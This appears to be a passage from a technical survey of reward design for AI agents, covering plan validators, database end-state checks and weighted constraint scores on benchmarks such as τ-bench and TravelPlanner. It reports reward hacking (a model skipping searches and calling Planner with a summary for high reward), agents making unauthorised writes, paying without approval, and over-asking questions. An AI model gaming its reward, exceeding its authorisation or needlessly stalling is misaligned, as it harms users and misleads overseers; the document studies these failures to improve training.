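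The practice was necessary because the untrained model almost never earned a reward when Belcamino and colleagues started reinforcement learning from it. An epoch of reinforcement learning took about five times as long as an epoch of imitation, even with twice as many graphics processors, so reaching the plateau took no less time overall.

In the unseen domains, most of the model's actions were possible, but its plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The models trained only by imitation did the same, so the reward can't be the cause. The 0% also doesn't apply to language models in general. Corrêa and colleagues gave much larger models 360 new planning problems and checked the answers with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner they tested. Gemini still solved 231 when they replaced all the meaningful names with random strings.

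### A small reward for doing very little

VAL's verdict is either valid or not, but the reward in this experiment had four values:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan runs and reaches the goal | +1 |
| The plan runs but doesn't reach the goal | +0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |
| An action's precondition fails | −0.1 |

These values rank some failures in an odd order. The problems below follow from the arithmetic, but Belcamino and colleagues did not report seeing them in training.

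Suppose a task needs 30 steps and the model gets 29 right but tries one action too early. It earns −0.1, which is less than the 0 it would earn for malformed text or the 0.1 it would earn for writing a single harmless step and stopping. The office assistant could earn 0.1 every time by finding a room and doing nothing else.

Whether that earns more reward than a serious attempt depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. If it succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails on a precondition, its average reward is p − 0.1(1 − p), or 1.1p − 0.1. This is more than 0.1 only if p is above 2/11, about 18%. If p is below 1/11, about 9%, even malformed text has a higher average reward. So the reward favors giving up on the hardest tasks, where the model most needs to practise.

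GRPO magnifies the small differences in reward. Suppose a group of three contains the 30-step plan with one mistake (reward −0.1), the malformed text (0) and the one-step plan (0.1). Their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the one-step plan is reinforced nearly as strongly as a complete success would be. If a valid plan replaces the malformed text, the valid plan's advantage is +1.39 and the one-step plan's falls to −0.49. The problem therefore comes from groups with no success, which make up about 73% of groups of three when p is 10%.

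The results table doesn't show whether this effect occurred. The model trained on VAL's verdicts did badly at Parking, where success was rare early on. But a model that had imitated standard-format plans for one epoch reached only 10% there, so too little training would explain the result equally well.

A safer scale would give malformed text the lowest reward, and give 0 both to a plan with a failed precondition and to one that runs but misses the goal. A serious attempt would then never have a lower average reward than a perfunctory one. The drawback is that groups without a successful plan would provide less guidance, a problem that the theory of reward shaping addresses.

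### Scoring each step by searching ahead

A validator can detect that a plan failed, but an early step may have ruined the plan long before any precondition failed. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes to marked squares. Pushing a box into a corner is legal, but the box can't be pushed out again. To detect that a move has ruined the plan, a program has to search for a way to finish from the new position.

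Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use such a search to give every step one of five scores:

| Category | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | A precondition fails | 0 |
| Dead end | The goal is no longer reachable | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The best way on returns to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The step is possible but on no shortest plan | 0.75 |
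| Optimal | The step is on at least one shortest plan | 1 |

The program first checks the action's preconditions. If they hold, it applies the action and runs Fast Downward from the resulting state, with settings that guarantee an optimal plan. If there is no plan, the step is a dead end. If the plan returns to an earlier state, the step counts as backtracking. Otherwise the program checks whether the step belongs to any optimal plan. When all actions count equally, the step belongs to one if the shortest plan from the new state is exactly one step shorter than the shortest plan from the old state.

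At the start of the errands, A1, B1 and C1 would all score 1, and A2, B2 and C2 would all score 0.

Pisano and Navigli produce data by scoring several random actions in a state, moving one step along an optimal plan, and repeating until they reach the goal. They collected 984,974 scored steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains. The procedure never continues from a bad action, so the data contain no examples of recovering from one. The procedure also needs problems small enough to solve optimally, and the average shortest plan has only about eight steps.

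The scores then train a learned judge like the one in *PRO-CUA*. An existing judge, trained on mathematics, found the first mistake in 9.5% of the faulty solutions from a domain called Rooms. After further training on the planning data, which did not include Rooms, it found the first mistake in 83.1%. It also correctly passed 98.9% of the faultless solutions, down from 100%. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematics, this judge's score hardly changed (73.5 to 73.6), though a weaker judge's score rose from 30.4 to 44.0. The experiments did not test whether an agent trained with these judges plans better.

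A designer would need to be careful about using the five scores directly as rewards for an agent. A dead end scores higher than an impossible action but can do more harm. In an office, the dead end might be a payment to the wrong account, while an impossible action may do no harm because the payment system rejects it. If the designer added up the scores over a plan, twelve suboptimal steps would earn 9 points and six optimal ones only 6.

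### A checker for household tasks

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, built a checker for BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities for simulated robots. Each activity comes with a formal description of its objects, initial state and goal, but not of the actions, so the researchers supplied a library of 34 actions with preconditions and effects. The checker takes milliseconds per plan, while a full physics simulation would be too slow for training.

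Unlike a strict validator, this checker carries on after a failed precondition and records the error. It reports the share of goal conditions that the plan achieves, g, and whether there were any errors. The main part of the reward is

R = −0.5 + 2.5g − (1 if there was any error) + (0.5 if g = 1)

A plan that reaches the whole goal without errors scores 2.5, and one that achieves nothing but makes no errors scores −0.5. The penalty is the same for one error as for twenty, so a plan that reaches the whole goal with any number of errors scores 1.5, the same as an error-free plan that achieves 80% of the goal.

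This weighting may suit a simulated kitchen, but it would be dangerous in an office. If the assistant does two errands properly and leaves the invoice alone, g is 2/3 and the reward is about 1.17. If it also pays the invoice without reading it, and the checker counts the payment, the reward rises to 1.5.

The table shows results on 97 tasks kept out of training, each tested with both a one-armed and a two-armed robot. A "strict pass" is a plan that reaches the whole goal with no errors.

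| Model with 8 billion parameters | Strict pass | Whole goal reached, errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| After imitating plans that passed the checker | 92.3% | 95.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| With an added reward for short answers | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The best of the larger models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a strict-pass rate of 93.8%. Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the small model reached the goal, but it removed nearly all the illegal steps. The generous score for illegal plans therefore did no visible harm here. The small model could already reach the goal in most cases, and a plan without illegal steps scored a full point higher.

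However, the same checker provided the reward and graded the results, so the 97.3% measures how well the model satisfies the checker's rules, not how often a robot following the plan would finish the job.

### When the model of the task is wrong

A validator can only check what its model describes. The model of the errands above allows the assistant to pay the invoice twice. "Invoice paid" is still true after the second payment, so VAL would accept the plan. Adding "invoice not yet paid" to the preconditions of C2 fixes this, but somebody has to think of adding it. The model can also be too strict. If the user has already told the assistant the amount and the account, paying without reading the invoice is reasonable, but VAL would reject the plan.

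*Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, a 2013 paper on planning for emergency response teams, lists the same kinds of flaw. A PDDL description might give the wrong number of responders or leave out constraints that people take for granted.

The goal can also be wrong. In one BEHAVIOR-1K activity that Shi and colleagues examined, the instruction is to take three Easter eggs out of a basket and put them on the lawn next to a single tree. The official goal requires one of the eggs to be next to a shrub, so a robot that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

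The action library has a different weakness. The first version had 14 actions, which could not produce many of the facts that the 1,000 goals mention. An automatic procedure proposed more actions and merged similar ones, and 20 remained after a language model reviewed them. One of these, "repair", makes a broken object no longer broken. Such actions make every goal expressible, but they can also leave out most of the steps a task needs, so a plan to repair a lamp passes even if the robot has no way to repair it.

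A plan that passes a check against a formal model can still fail in use if the model does not match the environment. In *SCOPE*, Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several planning systems in simulated homes. A system that relied on a conventional planner completed 90.1% of the tasks when only its own actions changed the home, but 56.3% when the tasks kept introducing properties and dependencies that its model lacked. Their own system, which also updates its model after actions fail in the simulated home, completed 88.2% and 87.6% under the same two conditions. They warn against updating the model only from the errors the validator reports, because a change that makes a plan pass can make the model less accurate.

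The checking program may also have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that VAL's code for actions that take time is complicated and hard to inspect, and offers a validator with a mathematical proof of correctness. Such a proof guarantees that the program applies the planning language's rules correctly, but not that the designer described the task correctly.

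The risk is greatest when the agent writes the description itself. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a language model to turn a plain English request into PDDL files, using feedback on whether the planner Fast Downward can solve them. That feedback alone can't distinguish a faithful description from one that makes the task easier. If the model left the invoice out of the goal, the planner would still find a plan, but one that left the invoice unpaid.

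## Checking the state the agent leaves behind

A formal validator needs a description of every action. When the agent works in software, the software determines what each action does, so the designer can let the agent run and then inspect the databases, files and messages it leaves behind. For the office assistant, an end-state check tests whether the assistant booked a room, sent a letter and made a payment, regardless of the steps it took.

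All 90 valid orders of the six steps should pass, but only if the inspected state doesn't depend on the order. Mail and payment systems usually store timestamps and number their records consecutively, so two valid orders leave slightly different databases. The designer has to exclude those fields from the comparison.

### Comparing databases and testing for changes

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides an early and widely used check of this kind. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and changes records through tools while following a written policy. Each task comes with a reference list of tool calls, and the database those calls produce is the target. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its final database is identical to the target and its messages contain any information the task requires,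 and 0 otherwise.

The reference plan therefore only defines an end state. Looking up extra records doesn't directly count against the agent, because reading doesn't change the database. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that when Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the airline tasks, each extra or missing step relative to the reference plan cut its odds of passing by 96% if the step changed the state, and by 19% if it only read data.

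In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the whole database to match the expected one, so an unrelated change that is still there at the end fails the task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), however, describes τ-bench as checking only the target state and missing unrelated changes.

AppWorld, also from 2024, replaced the single target with tests. Its agents write programs that operate nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains agents on AppWorld, each of AppWorld's 750 tasks has several hand-written assertions about the final database, all of which must hold. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) says these tests check for unintended changes as well as task completion. For the errands, one test might require a payment for the right invoice and another that no other payment exists.

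Both designs are still in use. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the database comparison for the shop and the airline but added a telecom domain that relies on assertions, such as a test that the customer's phone has service. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026, adds a bank and grades those tasks by whether the agent updated the bank's database correctly. AppWorld's engine now also runs newer benchmarks with their own tests, such as the one in *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026).

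### Several good outcomes, one on the list

Suppose rooms 2 and 5 are both free and large enough, and the reference plan books room 2. If the assistant books room 5, it fails an exact comparison, because that check allows any sequence of actions but only one final state.

Cuadron and colleagues found real cases of this when they reviewed every τ-bench task. In one airline task, the target was a booking with no checked bags, so the grader failed an equally valid booking with three free bags. In others, a customer with two credit cards on file asked to pay with "the credit card", and the grader accepted only one of them. They judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail.

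Some targets were wrong. One required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent therefore had to break the policy to pass.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
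|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The corrections also made the instructions clearer, so we can't attribute the whole gain to fairer grading. But errors large enough to reverse a ranking of models could also reverse the ranking of attempts within a GRPO group.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a leaderboard for AI agents, also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The best accuracy there is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems. Sierra has since made corrections based on outside audits, and τ³-Bench includes more than 75 fixes, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

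The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which an error by the customer prevented the agent from finishing the task. A state check scores those runs 0 even if the agent did nothing wrong.

One remedy is to accept more than one outcome. Cuadron and colleagues listed several acceptable outcomes for some tasks, including one where the total number of bags could be 0, 3, 6 or 9. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines success as reaching any state in an acceptable set. For the errands, the designer could list every suitable room, or write a test that the booked room has enough seats and is free at the right time. The test is safer because it still works if someone adds a room to the building.

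### Damage outside the inspected fields

Tests of the desired result can miss other changes the agent made. If every suitable meeting room is taken, an agent asked to book one might delete a colleague's booking and take the room. A check only for the user's booking would still pass.

The telecom tasks in τ²-Bench can have the same problem, because only their assertions decide success. An agent that restores a customer's service but also makes an unwanted change elsewhere in the account would pass unless an assertion covers that change.

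Comparing whole databases catches the deleted booking but misses harm that doesn't change the database. If a customer-service agent tells one customer another's home address, the records stay the same, and τ-bench's check on the conversation only tests whether the required information is present. An agent can also pass by doing too little. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found some τ-bench tasks counted empty responses as success.

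### The right result by an unauthorised step

The third kind of failure leaves nothing wrong in the final state. Suppose the user asks to approve an invoice before the assistant pays it. If the assistant pays the correct amount without asking, the payment record may be identical to that of an approved payment. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" because an agent could process a return without the confirmation the policy requires.

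To catch such steps, a check has to examine what the agent did along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task separately specifies the conditions that the final state must meet and the changes that the user has authorised.

The checking program extracts every successful state-changing call, called a write, from the agent's trajectory. It records the tool, the action, the item changed, the fields changed, and whether anyone outside the workspace can see the effect. It then replays the writes in order from the initial state, to test the goal, and separately works out

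unauthorised writes = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where W is the set of writes the agent made, A_explicit is the set the user authorised, and the backslash means "except those in". A_implicit has only one rule: the agent may mark an email as read if it also does something else with it, such as reply. Any write left over is a side effect, even if the agent later undoes it.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's email complaining about a software fault. The authorised set contains one write, a reply to the sender. A support ticket about the same complaint is also open. Four of the 11 models tested met the goal by sending the reply, but then added an unrequested comment to the ticket.

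Other tasks include lookalike emails, repeating meetings, and events with outside guests. In 45 tasks the request is ambiguous, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. The authorised set is empty for these tasks because the agent is instructed to ask a question when a request is unclear. Any write before it asks counts as a violation.

Each model attempted each task once, which gives 2,211 model-task pairs.

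| Tasks | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised write | Share among runs that met the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,211 | 15.2% | 12.8% |
| Ambiguous | 495 | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Not ambiguous | 1,716 | 8.4% | 4.1% |

Ambiguous tasks supply 192 of the 252 runs behind the 12.8% figure. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them meets the goal by default. The 4.1% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often an agent finished a clearly stated task and also did something unauthorised. That is still about one success in 25, and a check of the goal alone would give all of those runs full marks.

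Success rates were also a poor guide to side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the method is likely to stay useful longer than the rates.

The definition depends on whether the agent had permission, not on whether it did harm. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 writes without seeing the program's verdicts. At least two of the three people gave the same definite answer for 78 writes, and the program agreed with 72 of those answers. In the other six cases, the program flagged a write that the majority considered authorised. The remaining 28 writes had no clear majority, which suggests that for many office actions there is no settled answer about what a request permits.

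A penalty on unauthorised writes would also need a counterweight, since an agent can avoid it by always asking instead of acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, at 5.5%, but it also asked unnecessary questions most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

A reward that covers only the goal has the opposite problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction telling agents to ask before making any change that outsiders would see or that affects an item the user hadn't named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the instruction cut the share of runs with unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered their goal rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. A goal-only reward would count the lower goal rates but not the reduction in unauthorised writes, so it would train the agent to stop asking.

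### What to do about unlisted changes

Every end-state check needs a rule for changes that the designer didn't list. *Agent-Diff* forbids them. Its 224 tasks use copies of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The checker compares the tables saved before and after a run to find which records the agent added, deleted or modified. Each assertion describes an expected change and how many times it should occur, for example one new payment with invoice number 4417. Any change that doesn't match an assertion fails the task, unless it affects only ignored fields, such as the time of the last update.

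The count would catch an assistant that pays the invoice twice, which the planning model in the previous section allowed. But the rule also fails an assistant that does all three errands and also saves the letter's address as a new contact, even though many users would welcome the new contact.

The table compares four rules on this case and three others. We assume that the goal tests and the list of authorised writes cover every suitable room, that the check ignores times and record numbers, and that the last rule also requires the goal to be met.

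| The assistant does all three errands, but it… | Identical database | Goal tests only | Goal tests, no other changes | Goal tests, every write authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| books a different, equally suitable room | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| saves the address as a contact | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| deletes a colleague's booking | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| deletes a colleague's booking, then restores it exactly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

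If the user is happy to have the new contact, the first two rows should pass and the last two should fail. No rule gets all four right. The last rule comes closest, and the designer could fix its remaining error by adding contacts to its authorised list, but would have to think of doing so. The designer must foresee every harmless change if the rule is strict, or every harmful change if it is loose.

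Some benchmarks take a middle course by listing what the agent must not use or change. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, lists forbidden tools and protected parts of the state for its tasks. In one test, its checker rejected a run that had changed a protected loyalty record. This rule allows new contacts, but it protects colleagues' bookings only if someone has listed them. Liang and colleagues require the agent to preserve "relevant existing state", so the designer must decide what is relevant.

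A forgotten harmless change is easier to discover than a forgotten harmful one. Forgetting a harmless change makes good attempts fail, and reading a few of them reveals the cause, whereas attempts that make a forgotten harmful change pass, so nobody has a reason to read them. This is a reason to start with a strict rule and relax it as harmless cases turn up. The drawback is that, until then, an attempt that does everything right but also saves one contact earns 0, the same as an attempt that does nothing.

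In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models made 421 unauthorised writes under the strict rule. Relaxing the rule to forgive routine bookkeeping, such as marking any email as read or commenting on a ticket the user had asked the agent to change, removed only 12. Forgiving every extra change to items the agent was allowed to change lowered the share of runs with a violation from 15.2% to 13.3%. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowered it to 7.6%, half the original share. So in these tasks the strict rule mostly caught changes to the wrong items rather than minor details. The tasks were designed to tempt agents into such mistakes, though, and ordinary office work might produce a larger share of harmless extras.

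### When the recorded state is wrong or unfinished

All these rules depend on the software having done what it reported. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this on 34 state-changing tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One was in the telecom domain of τ²-Bench, where a tool that sells extra mobile data should refuse if the customer's line is suspended, but the code for that check was switched off. In a test, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

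They then built 1,120 runs that triggered this fault. The grader passed every sale to a suspended line, but failed the runs when they used a repaired tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions trigger the fault, so it may have had little effect on published scores. Training is riskier, because an agent that tries many different actions is more likely to find such a fault, and the reward would then reinforce the actions that trigger it.

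MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records, doesn't change a record when an agent asks it to. It only returns a message that the request "executed successfully", and the grader checks only that the request had the right contents. An agent trained on this reward would learn to send well-formed requests but would have no reason to confirm that a record had changed.

The timing of the check also matters. If the payment system takes a minute to process the invoice, a check made as soon as the assistant stops will find no payment. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed a fixed series of tool calls 200 times, with delays of up to a quarter of a second before a change took effect. All 200 changes eventually succeeded, but an immediate check recorded only the 50 that had no delay. They chose the delays themselves, so the result shows that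 an early check can miss successful changes, but not how often this happens in practice.

In the same study, when two successive runs used the same service, a late change from the first altered the score of the second in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run separate storage prevented this completely. Separate storage is essential for GRPO, which compares many attempts at the same task. If 16 copies of the assistant shared one calendar with a single suitable room, the first to book it would pass and the other 15 would fail, however well they had planned.

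## Combining many constraint checks into one score

An end-state check works when the agent records something in a database, such as a booking or a payment. A travel itinerary is only a document until someone acts on it, and thousands of itineraries may suit the same trip. A designer can still check one by listing the conditions that every good itinerary should meet and testing each of them. The reward must then combine the passes and fails into one number, and the method of combining them determines which flawed itineraries training favors.

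Much of the research uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024. A typical easy request asks for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, with a budget of $1,400. The agent searches a local database of nearly four million records, mostly flights, and writes a day-by-day plan. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, list the official checks, which fall into two groups:

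- Eight commonsense rules apply to every plan, although the request doesn't mention them. For example, every hotel must exist in the database, the plan can't repeat a restaurant, and each stay must be at least as long as the hotel's minimum.
- User constraints come from the request. They cover the budget, house rules such as a ban on smoking, room type, cuisine and transport.

A plan passes only if it meets every check in both groups. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when the benchmark came out, and that GPT-5 later passed 21.2%.

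This method's errors come from the list of checks. The restaurant rule produces a false negative if the traveller would happily eat at the same place twice. The list can also be incomplete. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the checks in several travel benchmarks and found that TravelPlanner has none for opening hours, so a plan to visit a museum on a day when it is closed could pass.

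### Fractions, all-or-nothing scores, weights and gates

Zhu and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn, trained agents on TravelPlanner with a reward that combines the checks in several ways at once:

r = F · (λ₁c + λ₂u + λ₃C + λ₄U + λ₅P)

- F is 1 if the plan follows the required format, and 0 otherwise.
- c is the share of commonsense rules that the plan meets, and u is the share of user constraints.
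- C is 1 if the plan meets all the commonsense rules, and U is 1 if it meets all the user constraints. Otherwise they are 0.
- P is 1 if the plan passes, which means that C and U are both 1.

The fractions c and u give partial credit, while C, U and P are all-or-nothing scores. If the format check F fails, nothing else counts. Zhu and colleagues tried three settings of the weights λ₁ to λ₅. The dense score sets all five to 1, the category-level score keeps only C, U and P, and the sparse score keeps only P.

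The table scores five plans for a request with four user constraints.

| Plan | Dense | Category-level | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every check | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Breaks one commonsense rule | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks one user constraint | 2.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks one of each | 1.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets every check, but in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dense score still rewards a plan that meets every constraint far more than one that narrowly misses. Satisfying a seventh commonsense rule adds 0.125, while satisfying the eighth adds 2.125 if the plan already meets the user constraints, because C and P also switch on.

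Checks can differ in importance even when every weight is 1. In an easy request like the trip to Myrtle Beach, the budget is the only user constraint, so breaking it loses u, U and P together. A plan that is one dollar over budget but otherwise perfect scores 2. A plan that keeps to the budget but books two nights at a hotel with a three-night minimum scores 2.875, although the traveller can't book it. If both were in the same GRPO group, training would favor the plan that can't be booked. In a request with four user constraints, the plan that is one dollar over budget would score 2.75. The penalty for breaking the budget therefore depends on how many other constraints the user set, which few designers would intend.

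### Dense and sparse scores in training

Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3. They used GRPO with eight attempts per request, 180 training requests and 500 training steps, and ran each setting five times. They also tried a curriculum that starts with the dense score, moves to the category-level score and ends with the sparse score. The table gives average pass rates on the test requests.

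| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Category-level | 13.3% (3 of 5 runs collapsed) | 44.1% |
| Sparse | 0.0% (5 of 5 runs collapsed) | 44.3% |
| Curriculum | 27.1% | 47.0% |

The 8B model failed with the sparse score because GRPO gives no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. It never passed a test request before training, so it had almost no chance of producing a first success. The 32B model passed 0.6% of the time. If all requests were equally hard, about one group in 21 would contain a success, which was evidently enough for it to start learning.

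For the 32B model, the choice of reward made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to the average result. Results varied more between runs with the sparse reward (95% confidence interval ±14.1 points) than with the dense one (±8.0).

Zhu and colleagues then trained both models for longer with the dense score, the 8B model for 3,000 steps and the 32B model for 2,000. Their average pass rates peaked at nearly the same level, 56.4% and 56.9%. The 8B model needed about 3.5 times less computation than the 32B model to reach 90% of the larger model's peak. Pass rates fluctuated during the longer runs, and in one of them the 32B model's rate fell from 44% to 26% before recovering to 51%.

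These results might suggest that small models need dense scores. Wu and colleagues tested this with even smaller models, but first trained them to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories from a stronger model. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 1,000 synthetic requests, using the same four kinds of reward.

| Pass rate | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
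| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Category-level | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse score worked at every size, even for a model less than a fifth as large as the one that collapsed. A model that passes 6.9% of the time has at least one success in about 44% of its groups of eight, again assuming equally hard requests. So the collapse was probably due more to a lack of early successes than to model size. Another of their experiments supports this explanation: a 3B model trained only on hard requests, where successes are rare, reached 25.9%, while one trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests reached 49.9%.

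Wu and colleagues conclude that small models do best with a curriculum and larger ones with a dense score. This seems too strong, because the best and worst rewards are only 3 to 6 points apart at each size and the table gives no margins of error. In Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs of the 32B model, chance alone could produce gaps that large.

Training with the dense score also hurt performance outside travel. Wu and colleagues tested the 7B models on seven sets of factual questions to be answered with a search tool. Average accuracy was 41.9% after imitation. It fell to 36.7% after training with the dense score but rose to 42.9% with the category-level one. Zhu and colleagues saw less of this problem. Their models mostly kept or improved their scores on other benchmarks, although the 8B model got worse on two of seven measures after 3,000 steps.

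### Do all three weightings have the same best policy?

Zhu and colleagues state that all their weightings preserve the same optimal policy, so the dense score should speed up learning without changing what the agent ultimately learns. This is true if a single policy can find a valid plan every time, and they say that every request has at least one. Such a policy always earns the maximum, which is 5, 3 or 1 depending on the weighting, and any policy that sometimes fails earns less on average. The best policies are then the same under all three weightings.

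But a valid plan may exist without the model being able to find it, and no model in these experiments came close to passing every request. When perfection is out of reach, the weightings can disagree about which policy is better. Compare two policies:

| Average score | Fully passes 40% of requests, scores 0 on the rest | Never passes, but always meets 7 of 8 commonsense rules and all user constraints |
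|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.0 | 2.875 |
| Category-level | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Sparse | 0.4 | 0 |

The dense score is higher for the policy that never produces a usable itinerary. With this weighting, the first policy would have to pass more than 57.5% of requests to score higher, and Zhu and colleagues' best average was 56.9%. With the category-level score, it would have to pass more than a third.

The example is extreme, since a real agent usually earns partial credit on the requests it fails. But the same reversal appears in Wu and colleagues' results. Their 7B model trained with the sparse score passed 60.9% of requests, and the one trained with the category-level score passed 58.9%. Adding up the five published averages for each model gives dense scores of about 3.68 and 3.83, so the dense score ranks the model with fewer passes higher. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this makes the dense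 score hackable. (Potential-based shaping, another way to add intermediate rewards, provably avoids such reversals.)

These experiments show little sign that the disagreement did harm, since dense scores produced pass rates about as good as sparse ones, or better. The disagreement matters more when someone chooses between saved versions of a model. The version with the highest dense reward may not pass most often, so the pass rate is the safer guide.

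### A gate that led to one answer for every request

TravelPlanner's original scoring code contains another gate. It checks the "hard" constraints only if a plan satisfies all the "easy" ones. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used this score to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The reward seemed to rise steadily, but when they read the output, they found the model was giving nearly the same response to every request.

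In this setup, the agent can search for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and it finishes by calling a tool named Planner. One request was for a seven-day trip from Punta Gorda to three cities in Wisconsin on a budget of $5,700. The model listed the searches it ought to make in its reasoning, but it made none of them and immediately called Planner with a short summary of the request.

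According to Penaloza and colleagues, the model had learned that calling Planner ends the conversation and, with certain wording, reliably earns a high reward. Nearly all of that reward came from the easy constraints. The gate encouraged this shortcut because it gives no reward for progress on hard constraints until every easy constraint is met. An agent that finds a restaurant with the right cuisine but makes a mistake about the hotel gets no credit for the cuisine. Such a habit is also hard to correct with GRPO, because a group of nearly identical attempts contains no better one to reinforce.

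They replaced the single gate with many small ones. The new score checks each easy constraint separately and, if the plan meets it, checks the related hard constraint. For example, it checks dietary restrictions once the agent has booked a restaurant, whatever has happened with the hotel. Careful work on one part of the trip now raises the score even if another part fails.

Penaloza and colleagues used the repaired score in their main experiments, but their account of the problem doesn't directly compare the two scores, so the diagnosis, though plausible, rests mostly on reading the model's output. The repair may not remove the shortcut completely, since the new score only makes searching more rewarding and an agent can still call Planner without searching. The case also shows why a rising score on new requests is weak evidence of progress. The test curve rose along with the training curve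 because the same faulty score produced both.

### Gates that put feasibility first

A plain sum lets success on one check make up for failure on another. The office assistant could make up for paying the wrong account by choosing an excellent room. A gate prevents this, and Qu and colleagues, most of whom work at the travel company Trip.com, built their reward around one:

| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
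| Breaks a format rule, for example by inventing a hotel | −3 |
| Has a valid format but breaks a commonsense rule | 0 |
| Passes both | 2, plus points for quality and for the user's preferences |

A feasible plan always scores at least 2 points higher than an infeasible one. The quality points cover, for example, how full each day is and whether nearby attractions are grouped together.

In GRPO, this gate also changes what the model learns first. Suppose a group of eight contains two plans with format errors (−3), three mediocre feasible plans (2.4) and three good ones (2.8). The advantages are about −1.73, +0.49 and +0.66, so training reinforces the mediocre plans almost as strongly as the good ones. If all eight plans are feasible, half mediocre and half good, the advantages are −1 and +1. Training therefore strongly favors good plans over mediocre ones only once the model has mostly stopped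 making format errors.

A penalty outside the gate can undo this ordering. Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, trained an agent to infer travellers' preferences from their past clicks and bookings. Their reward is

R = format × (commonsense + preferences) − (1 if any tool or memory call failed)

If the two scores in brackets are the shares of constraints met, the trained 8B model received a reward of about 0.8 to 0.95 for a typical plan. One failed call would bring that below zero, so the plan would score lower than badly formatted text with no failed calls, which gets 0. The penalty for failed calls still seems to have helped. Without it, the share of requests that ended in a properly formed plan fell from 96.5% to 86.7%, because the agent got stuck repeating bad calls. The share of plans that met every constraint hardly changed (4.75% and 4.32%).

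### Choosing weights by asking experts

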